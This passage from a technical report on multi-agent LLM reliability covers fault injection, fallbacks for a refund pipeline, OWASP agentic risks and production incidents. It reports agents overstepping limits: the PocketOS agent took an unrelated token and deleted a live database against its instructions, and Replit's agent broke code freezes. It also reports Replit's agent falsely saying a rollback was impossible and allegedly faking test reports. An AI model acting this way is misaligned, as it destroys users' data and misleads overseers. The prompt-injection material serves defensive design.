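Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report results that seem to break this limit. Groups of seven language-model agents, six of them labelled malicious, reached the right answer on 70% to 90% of GSM8K problems, depending on the topology.

The six "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo with the same helpful instructions as the honest agent, which ran the stronger GPT-4o-mini, so they were not trying to deceive anyone. Zheng and colleagues chose ten problems that the weaker model tended to get wrong, but it still often got them right. In the fully connected group, 62.9% of the answers given before any discussion were correct, an average of 4.4 out of seven. Even if the honest agent was always right, more than half of the "malicious" agents' first answers must have been right too.

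The task also helped, because an agent can check the answer to a school mathematics problem by solving it again. One capable agent can therefore reject six wrong answers without trusting the others. Deciding whether a request is safe to answer takes judgement, and on that task the same groups scored from 10% to 90%. These results fit the explanation, but the evidence is weak because each task had only ten questions.

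Zheng and colleagues then had the groups choose the answer with the highest average confidence. When agents stated their own confidence, the groups got 90% to 100% of the mathematics problems right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. When a classifier estimated confidence from the models' internal activations, the groups got every question right on both tasks, although only one in seven first answers was correct. The researchers had trained the classifier on answers marked right or wrong, so it worked as a verifier. It also needs access to every model's activations. A real attacker could make an agent claim complete confidence in a false answer, but no agent in these tests was instructed to do so.

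These results are consistent with the bound, which guarantees agreement even when lying agents do the most damage they can, because the experiment measured average accuracy with weak but cooperative agents. In the refund pipeline, subagents can't work out what a customer paid by reasoning about the complaint, so the verifier must check the refund against the order database. This check will block a $600 refund even if all seven subagents request it.

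### Current guidance and the evidence for it

Jing and colleagues sort the defences by five boundaries: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, a decision and its execution, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. A designer looks for the boundary that fails first and then for those that can contain the damage. Isolation fails when the message subagent reads the hostile complaint, and payment rights, fixed fields and memory limits contain the damage. Jing and colleagues suggest that separating memory and privileges may prove more durable than filtering prompts alone.

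The most widely used checklist comes from OWASP, an open community for software security. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes its ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. More than 100 experts contributed, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). Their agreement is a good guide to what can go wrong but doesn't show which remedies work. The table compares common recommendations, several of them from Shah's summary, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, with the evaluations described above.

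| Recommendation | OWASP risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep untrusted text from choosing actions | Goal hijack (ASI01) | Tested. CaMeL and CapLite stopped almost every attack, but agents completed less than half as many tasks in the tests by Xu and colleagues. |
| Limit each agent's tools and permissions | Tool misuse (ASI02), privilege abuse (ASI03) | Partly tested. With GPT-5.2, Progent cut successful false-data attacks from 49.1% to 22.2%. |
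| Use short-lived credentials for a single task | Privilege abuse (ASI03) | Not tested. The evaluations measured whether attacks succeed, not how much a quick revocation saves. |
| Divide memory between agents | Memory poisoning (ASI06) | Not tested. The attacks arrived through tool results. |
| Sign messages between agents | Insecure communication (ASI07) | Not tested. A signature proves who sent a report, but a compromised subagent can sign a false one. |
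| Have a person approve risky actions | Misplaced human trust (ASI09) | Failed in one demonstration, where the person saw only the agent's mistaken account. |

The untested measures are still worth using because they take little effort to add and their effect can be predicted from how they work. For example, a payment service that rejects expired credentials will do so regardless of what text the model has processed.

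In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new edition of its separate list of risks for language-model applications, which it had checked against thousands of incidents. Excessive agency, meaning more tools or permissions than the job requires, now ranks third. The project also took over the Agent Control Standard, which defines points in an agent's loop where outside software can enforce a policy. A shop could block payments above the recorded price at such a point, and keep the rule if it later switched frameworks.

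## Falling back to a reduced service

When retries, a restored checkpoint and a replacement subagent have all failed, the pipeline has to deliver less. It can switch to a backup model, use a simpler method, rely on saved data, give a partial answer, stop making changes, pass the case to a person or shut down. Developers need to choose among these options before anything breaks. tianpan.co's *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write* (2026) describes teams that specify normal operation in detail but leave failures to error handlers scattered through the code. Five engineers then ship five different fallbacks, and nobody reviews how they combine.

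### An ordered chain for refunds

AWS's 2026 guidance for agent builders recommends falling back from a primary tool to a secondary one, then to a degraded mode, and finally to a person. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends keeping this order in a shared list of tools rather than in each agent's code, so that it stays current when the tools change. The guidance often names AWS's own products as the solution and includes no measurements of how well the advice works.

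The table applies the idea to the refund pipeline, which normally pays up to $100 without an employee's approval.

| Level | When the pipeline uses it | What the pipeline may still do | What the customer with the $60 kettle gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Everything works. | Pay up to $100 after the verifier's check | $60 |
| Backup model | The main model's provider is down. | Pay up to $50 after the same check | $60, once an employee approves |
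| Simpler method | No model is available. | Replace the free-text complaint with a form, apply the 30-day rule in code and pay up to $50 after the same check | $60, once an employee approves |
| Saved data | The order database is down, but last night's copy is available. | Show the order and the date of the copy, but pay nothing | A provisional answer |
| Partial answer, read-only | No order data is available. | Explain the policy and record the complaint, but pay nothing and change no orders | The policy, a case number and a statement that the shop has paid nothing yet |
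| Person | The verifier is down, or the records conflict. | Collect the records for an employee, who decides | A later decision |
| Stop | No employee is available, or an attacker may control part of the pipeline. | Announce that the service is unavailable | A notice that the request has not gone through |

The pipeline doesn't have to pass through every level. A backup model can't help when the order database is down, so the pipeline should go straight to the saved copy. It shouldn't release money based on that copy, which doesn't show refunds made since last night. If a payment might already have gone out, the pipeline must not pay again at any level until someone has found out what happened.

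Ordinary code should choose the level of service, since a malfunctioning or compromised agent might pick one with fewer checks. AWS suggests a circuit breaker that cuts off a tool when half its calls fail within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row.

Passing cases to a person works only if enough people are available. If 1,000 requests arrive evenly over a day, a four-hour outage leaves about 167 cases, or about 14 hours of work at five minutes each. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends that staff rehearse the manual procedure.

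Fallbacks can also hide a decline in quality. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud* (2026) describes a typical sequence: a retry fails, a cheaper model answers, and a program rewrites its malformed output to look plausible and logs a warning that nobody reads. Suppose the main model decides 98% of refunds correctly and the backup 90%. If 30% of cases quietly go to the backup, overall accuracy falls to 95.6%, while the share of completed cases stays the same. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* therefore recommends logging which model and which search method produced each answer. The shop should also set an alarm on the share of cases that get reduced service.

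Some fallbacks skip a check. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu et al., 2026) describes a research system that holds back its final report until two kinds of reviewer have confirmed the answer and another agent has looked for an alternative. If outstanding work takes too long (300 seconds by default), these conditions become advisory so that the run can end. In runs that did not enforce the conditions, answers with both confirmations were right 86.4% of the time, compared with 35.3% for answers with neither. Part of this gap may exist because easier questions are more likely to be confirmed. Even so, a research system should label any unconfirmed answer it releases, and a refund pipeline should not release an unconfirmed payment.

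### What a failed subagent should report

The orchestrator can choose a level of service only if it knows what went wrong. Suppose the order subagent finds the kettle order but can't check for earlier refunds because the refund history times out. A structured failure report lets it return the order details, including the $60 the customer paid, and state that the refund check didn't finish. Reporting only the failure would discard the order details, and reporting only the payment would hide the missing check.

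| Field | Example | How the orchestrator uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Partial | It does not treat the task as finished. |
| Type of failure | Timeout | It considers a retry before a fallback. |
| What the subagent tried | Two queries for earlier refunds, 10 seconds each | It avoids repeating the same work. |
| Partial results | One kettle, $60 paid, 12 days ago | It keeps them and asks only for the rest. |
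| What is missing | Earlier refunds | It blocks the payment. |
| Could retrying help? | Yes, after 30 seconds | It waits if the deadline allows. |
| Actions taken | None | It knows that there is nothing to undo. |

Keeping partial results makes sense because, as *Dittany* (2026) points out, a failed run can contain useful work that the fault never touched.

The type of failure should come from a fixed list. The open-source orchestrator Bernstein uses codes such as "timeout", "rate_limit" and "missing_dependency", and its *Failure taxonomy* requires programs to treat any unrecognised code as "unknown" and escalate it in the default way. *Agent error handling*, from Google's agent framework Genkit, separates errors by who can fix them. A tool should throw an exception when the system can't safely continue, as in a database outage, and return a reason, such as "ORDER_NOT_FOUND", when the model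 can recover.

The harness should fill in as many of the report's fields as it can, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes a failure mode called "confident false missing", in which an agent declares a document unavailable without asking the agent that holds it. A log of the queries would show that it never asked. A crashed subagent can't write a report, so the harness must write one for it.

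Advice in a failure message can lead an agent to give up on a task it could finish. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) ran agents on a real installation of the code-hosting software GitLab and injected tool errors. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral invitation to continue or a list of unfinished steps with advice that ended "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." With GPT-4o mini, 142 of 216 runs succeeded after the neutral message and 124 after the advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral version succeeded, the agent had hit a rate limit of one or five seconds. After the advice, it made no further tool calls and reported that it could not finish, although it only needed to wait briefly. The closing instruction is probably the cause, but the experiment could not rule out other parts of the message.

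A revised version reported what had actually run and advised on the next step. With it, at least 161 of 192 runs on six related tasks reached the correct final state, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. Facts about the failed action may help more than general warnings, though the study did not separate the two.

### Gaps that a fluent summary hides

Suppose the orchestrator receives the partial report above and writes this note for the policy subagent: "The customer bought a kettle for $60 twelve days ago. It arrived cracked, which qualifies for a full refund." The note is accurate but doesn't mention that the check for earlier refunds failed, and a reader is less likely to notice that omission than a false statement.

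Information can also disappear before any agent reads it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that finds faults in records of Linux activity. The agent's harness cut off long tool results at a fixed length. This damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results, even though the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. Within the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but a list later in the text reached it in only 4.7%. In a separate set of runs, 98 of 554 workers passed on no findings, which looked the same as if they had found nothing.

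When tool results were truncated, the agent could sometimes find another route to the answer. In a controlled test, truncation raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68 without lowering accuracy. On one larger trace where no other route existed, the agent named the faulty service in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with truncated ones. A harness should therefore cut results only between whole records and state how many records it left out.

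A required-field rule prevents an incomplete note from triggering a payment. Before each payment, a program checks that the case has an order number, a price paid, a reason, and a result from the check for earlier refunds, each with the query that produced it. If any of these is missing, the program blocks the payment and adds a fixed sentence to the customer's letter: "We could not check for earlier refunds, so we have not paid anything yet." The model can write the rest of the letter but can't remove that sentence.

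The field must accept "not available" along with a reason. Otherwise, the rule pushes the agent to invent a value in order to finish.

A reviewing agent is a weaker safeguard. In Sabot (2026), Jeff Otterson planted 900 faults in pipelines built with LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The pipelines' own checks flagged a median of 16.7%. Telling reviewers to report every inconsistency before giving a verdict raised this to 55.0% on the cases in both tests. But the problems they reported often went uncorrected. One reviewer quoted two conflicting measurements and then approved the work. A program should hold a payment until someone has resolved the reviewer's objection.

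### When the orchestrator fails

To keep an orchestrator outage from stopping every case, AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends redundant orchestrators, stored state and agents that can finish their current work during a short outage. In the refund pipeline, this could work as follows:

1. A queue outside the orchestrator stores every task and keeps it until a subagent confirms that it has finished. After repeated failures, the task moves to a separate list for an employee.
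2. The orchestrator sends a heartbeat, a short signal that it is still running, every 10 seconds.
3. A subagent that has heard nothing for 20 seconds finishes any reading and stores its report, but starts no payment.
4. After 30 seconds of silence, a standby orchestrator takes over. It loads the saved state and continues from the queue.

The two time limits must be set so that the subagents stop starting payments before the standby begins giving orders, because the old orchestrator may only be slow. Each takeover can also raise a counter that is sent with every payment request, and a program in front of the payment service then rejects requests with an old number. The idempotency key is still needed to prevent a second payment if the first was under way when contact was lost.

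If each orchestrator is unavailable 0.5% of the time, one alone is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. Two that fail independently would both be down at the same time for about one minute, plus the time needed to switch. They don't fail independently if both depend on the same model provider, so the standby should use another provider or be an ordinary program that doesn't call an LLM.

Heartbeats detect crashes but not wrong answers. In every case examined in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, the failing component reported that it was operational.

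### Switching to a backup model

A second provider keeps the pipeline running through an outage, but its model may respond differently to the same instructions, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 did in Jia and colleagues' tests. In Sachin Gupta's experiments, recovery advice made GPT-4o mini give up when it hit rate limits. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded about 8 percentage points less often with advice than with neutral feedback, and every loss came during a burst of server errors. Results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were inconclusive. A recovery prompt that works for the main model therefore needs to be retested with the backup.

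Cheaper models can be good enough to fall back on. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as reliable as GPT-4o on 20 simple tasks and cost 1/82 as much. Both models are now old, and the tasks did not test resistance to attack.

Before relying on a backup, the shop can give both models the same saved cases and compare:

- the share of refunds they decide correctly
- the share of wrong payments they request, even if the verifier blocks them
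- the share of hostile messages they obey
- the share of reports that break the required format

The comparison should include the complete pipeline, because a weaker model may also produce errors that the current judge misses. Sabot's reviewers flagged 24.5% of silent switches to a weaker model but raised similar flags in 26.0% of fault-free runs, so their flags were not a useful sign that a switch had happened.

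The pipeline must also distinguish an outage from a refusal. Yoon and colleagues' system switches to a backup model when a response is empty or a safety filter has removed it. This is reasonable for harmless research questions that trigger a filter by mistake. In the refund pipeline, planted instructions may have triggered the filter, and resending the message gives the attacker another chance with each new model, so a refused message should go to a person.

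### Measuring degradation

A degradation test injects faults at several rates. For each fraction λ of failed calls, it records the share of cases the pipeline completes correctly, S(λ), and the share in which it takes a harmful action, H(λ). The remaining cases, a share of 1 − S(λ) − H(λ), end without harm but also without full service. Degradation is graceful if S falls slowly as λ rises, and safe if H also stays close to its fault-free value.

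Comparing designs by success rate alone can favour the worse one. Suppose one pipeline always answers and, when a fifth of its calls fail, pays 900 of 1,000 refunds correctly and 100 incorrectly. Another pays 800 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and passes the other 195 to an employee for review. If each wrong payment costs $15 and each review costs $5, the first pipeline costs $1,500 and the second costs $1,050, despite its lower success rate. For this reason, *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) corrupts two bits in a model's weights and records harmful behaviour separately from task success.

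The mix of injected faults should resemble the mix that occurs in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix on incidents from 1,774 code repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also varies whether a fault is permanent, transient or intermittent.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends deciding before each test which fallback should start, how much service the pipeline may lose and how quickly it must recover. AWS suggests running these tests at least monthly and blocking a new release if a test fails.

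### ReliabilityBench

Aayush Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reflects on its mistakes. Programs checked the final state of the simulated databases. The main experiment had 960 runs, some without faults and some with faults in roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls. Another 320 runs compared types of fault.

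Faults lowered reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, so Reflexion's extra reflection did not help. Rewording the tasks lowered success by a similar amount, from 96.9% to 88.1%.

Gupta ranks rate limits as the most harmful fault because 93.75% of runs succeeded under them, compared with 98.75% under timeouts. Each fault type had 80 runs, so the difference is five failures versus one, which is too small to support a ranking. The benchmark also measures only success, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that stops safely from one that books the wrong flight.

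### AgentChaos

AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's responses before they reach the agent, without changing the agent's code. Its *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists 65 fault configurations, including errors, timeouts, empty or shortened responses, garbled text and wrong formats. These faults can occur once, in a burst, at random or on every call. The tests covered five systems and four models. The table shows how many percentage points four of the systems lost on HumanEval's coding problems, averaged over the faults.

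| System | How its agents work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | In a fixed sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | In a debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | One writes code and one runs it, repeatedly | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | They revise the work together | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In the project page's figures, MapCoder lost at least 24 points more than any other system with all four models, while changing the model altered a system's loss by at most 6.5 points. A fixed sequence gives later agents few chances to replace a bad response, and a single early fault cut MapCoder's success by as much as 83.87 points. The page states that the ranking is identical for all four models, but its figures show that EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with every other model.

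Shortened responses did the most damage, more than crashes, because an agent can mistake the remaining text for a complete answer. Existing diagnostic methods identified this fault only 4.3% of the time, according to AgentChaos. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern with faulty tools. Five agent configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests with execution faults, but only 4.2 to 5.2 with faults in the data. A fallback that starts only after an error message would miss many of the most damaging failures.

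### Time to recovery

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, a standard measure for servers, to groups of agents. For each fault, the measure adds up the time needed to detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out. The study ran a three-step LangGraph workflow 200 times on news articles and counted a fault when the best search result matched the query too poorly. The median recovery took 6.21 seconds. Retrying a tool took 4.46 seconds, making a new plan 5.94, returning to an earlier state 6.99 and asking for human approval 12.22.

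These figures don't show how quickly real agents recover, because the experiment simulated the delays, including the human's. A real employee may take hours. Or also interprets the results too favourably. The average time between faults was 6.73 seconds, from which Or calculates a recovery ratio:

1 − 6.21 / 6.73 = 0.077

Or takes this to mean that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery. But in the paper's own model, the share of time in normal operation is

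6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%

The system therefore spent about 48% of its time recovering. When faults are this frequent, the ratio of 0.077 is only a very loose lower bound on normal operation.

When a failure is silent, most of the delay comes before detection. If the order subagent starts reporting list prices on Monday and an audit finds the error on Friday, a six-second repair adds almost nothing to the delay. The shop should measure the time from the first wrong report until the last case is corrected, and record detection time separately.

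### How many clean runs are enough

The rule of three, which puts the limit on the failure rate after n clean runs at 3/n, applies to harmful actions too. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no harmful action in n independent runs when each has probability p of one, to 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and showing it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one run fails, the shop needs about 475 runs in total to support the 1% claim.

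Each fallback level needs its own 300 clean runs, because runs with the main model don't test the backup. Testing the six reduced levels in the refund chain would therefore take 1,800 runs. Repeating 20 cases 15 times each does not provide 300 independent runs, because a pipeline that handles a case safely once will probably do so again. The test cases also need to resemble real requests and faults. A shop that can't do enough runs at some level can remove that level's permission to pay.

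## What production incidents show

Developers can inject only the faults they think of, and production incidents reveal others. In most of the public cases, a single agent with broad permissions deleted something important, so these cases provide much more evidence about credentials, backups and approval steps than about topology or voting. The same questions apply to each case: what the agent did, what should have stopped it, who noticed, what limited the loss, and how long recovery took.

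### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence a day later:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
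2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production data.
4. It sent a single delete request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

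The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. A token limited to web domains would have stopped the deletion whether or not the agent followed its instructions. Crane says Railway offered no such limits and that every token had full access. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but the older interface the agent used did not.

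Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The backups had disappeared along with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. After 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway employee says much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody else was handling the request.

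Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered all the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reported on 29 April that Crane had confirmed the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface and to the backups. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane accepted part of the blame, telling critics that PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer".

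Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. The delete request is much better established, since Crane and Railway both published it.

### Replit, July 2025

An agent's account of its own mistake can also delay recovery. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July 2025 he posted that it had deleted his database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said that this should never be possible.

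The freeze was only an instruction. Two days later the agent broke another freeze, and Lemkin concluded that Replit had no way to enforce one.

Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and posted on 19 July that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. After a failure, a pipeline should read the available restore points from the storage system instead of asking the agent that caused the damage.

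Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false test reports, but his account is the only evidence for this.

### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

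Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, cites four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a reply the next day.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". | User error: a misconfigured role gave too much access. |
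| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to track costs | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. | Peer review is now mandatory for access to production. |
| Another incident | Employees described an earlier outage involving a different Amazon AI tool. | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". |

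Amazon's reply does not mention Kiro's decision or the 13 hours, so both claims come only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Amazon's position on the other incident is also unclear. It had told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The two statements are compatible if the second incident happened outside AWS or in an internal system, but Amazon has not said which.

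The accounts agree that the agent had too much access. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argues, correctly, that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage with those permissions, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Whether an engineer would have done so makes little difference to a developer, because narrower permissions or a second approval would have stopped both the agent and the engineer.

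### Alexey Grigorev's course site, February 2026

Approval fails when the person doesn't know what the action will affect. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, explains how he lost the old site instead:

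1. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform started to build everything again, and he stopped it partway.
2. The agent began to delete the duplicates one by one.
3. Grigorev copied an archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the production system.
4. The agent proposed a faster method, a Terraform command that deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev let it run, thinking that the file listed only duplicates.

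The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of student work. Grigorev noticed when the site stopped loading. He expected to restore the previous night's snapshot, but the snapshots had disappeared with the database. He had to buy a support plan to get a fast reply from AWS, and it added about 10% to his bill. AWS still had a copy that he couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

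Several safeguards could have prevented this. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had switched off the agent's permission prompts and told it not to touch production. He had also rejected its advice to keep the two projects separate, which would have cost perhaps $5 to $10 more a month. He blames himself, not the agent. These details come only from him, though he had little reason to invent such an embarrassing account.

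His approval was reasonable when the file listed duplicates, but it became disastrous after the file changed to list the live system. An approval should therefore apply to an exact list of targets and expire if the list changes. In the refund pipeline, a program can save the details that the employee approved and block the payment if any of them has changed.

Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform. A nightly job restores the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that it works, because a "backup complete" message doesn't confirm that.

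He doubts that blocking particular commands would be enough. He recalls a post about a coding agent that could not use a delete command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but the PocketOS agent also looked for another way when its first credential didn't work. A development agent with no route to production can't delete the live database by any method.

### A television season that AI probably didn't delete

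On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, initially confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). TV4 later attributed the loss to a person. English-language coverage, including *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), appeared the day after Aftonbladet's report.

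TV4 investigated the loss of a season of a Swedish reality TV series and found that human error had deleted it, a backup had failed and no AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported the denial on 19 October. TV4 is the only source for its finding, but the claim that AI deleted the season comes only from unnamed sources, so the case should not count as an AI incident.

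The raw footage survived, so editors can make the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. Keeping a pipeline's inputs makes it possible to recover from a loss, but the recovery can still be slow.

### Failures of agent teams

These incidents don't show whether a second agent would have objected or whether a different topology would have limited the damage. A reviewing agent might have questioned the deletion at PocketOS, but a token with narrower permissions would have blocked it without relying on anyone's judgement.

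The more detailed first-hand accounts of several agents failing together come from experiments and development work. The lock problems at Cursor and the search for an invented contact list in AI Village wasted time and computing power, but no customer lost data or money. In its report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes agents that communicated through a channel nobody had designed, so the actual topology differed from the planned one.

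### Hochstein's argument

Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software reliability, argues that the measures people add to prevent failures also cause some of the worst ones. Hochstein, in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, proposed in 2017 that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve one of two things:

- a manual attempt to fix a minor problem
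- unexpected behaviour in a part of the system whose main purpose is reliability

His examples come from AWS. In 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system caused a large storage outage. In 2015, healthy database servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure presumably meant for fault tolerance. In 2012, a memory leak in a program that monitored servers caused the trouble.

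*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) extends the argument to agents that respond to outages. Hochstein expects that one day these agents will try to repair a complex fault and make it worse, although their supporters expect them to fix routine problems and call a person when they get stuck. People would arrive late to such an incident, face both the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs, and perhaps have to work against agents that are still making changes. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly warns that an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions based on it.

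The incidents support the first half of the conjecture better than the second:

- **PocketOS** fits if an agent's repair counts as a manual one. The agent deleted the volume to fix a minor credential problem.
- **Grigorev's site** fits best. Each step was an attempt to clean up after the previous one, and restoring the correct state file made the last step destructive.
- **Kiro** fits if the press account is right, since an AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.
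- **Replit** is unclear. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" at empty query results, which would make the deletion a misguided repair, but its statements about the rollback were false.

A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 involved no language model. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

These cases are a weak test of the conjecture, which is about highly reliable systems. Neither PocketOS nor Grigorev's site, DataTalks.Club, had an independent, up-to-date backup under its own control. The cases also don't match the 2026 prediction, because people noticed the problems quickly and did not have to compete with agents during the recovery. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, extra copies held by the cloud provider saved the data, so a reliability measure limited the loss.

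Even if Hochstein is right, automation may be worth having. Suppose a company would have 100 major outages without automated repair, and the automation prevents 95 of them but causes 10 new ones. The company then has 15 outages, 85% fewer, even though two-thirds of them involve the automation. The conjecture describes only the mix of incidents, so a company also needs to know the total.

His argument does justify limits on repair. In the refund pipeline, an agent that responds to faults could be allowed to restart a subagent or return a case to a checkpoint, but not to delete data or send money. After two failed repairs, the agent should stop and call an employee, who needs a log of every change the agent made and a way to cut off its access before starting work.

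### Which failures become news

Failures that safeguards contain rarely become public. Suppose agents make 1,000 serious mistakes and safeguards contain 990 of them. If one in 1,000 of the contained mistakes and half of the other 10 become public, readers will hear of about one contained mistake and five uncontained ones. Safeguards would seem to fail usually, although they worked 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, but public incidents probably do make safeguards look less reliable than they are.

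The few reported near misses tend to be anecdotes. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit describes AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database. Somebody caught it before release, so there was no outage to report.

Companies also influence which incidents the public learns about. Nolan cites a CNBC report that an internal Amazon document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The founders of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club chose to publish their stories, and the Kiro case became public because employees spoke to a newspaper.

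The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as the television story shows, because a rogue agent attracts more attention than a failed backup. Corrections then reach some accounts but not others. The model-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, produced for a public incident monitor, lists significant data loss but omits the recovery.

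According to Chandler, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Even a count this large doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of tasks agents carried out in that time is unknown.

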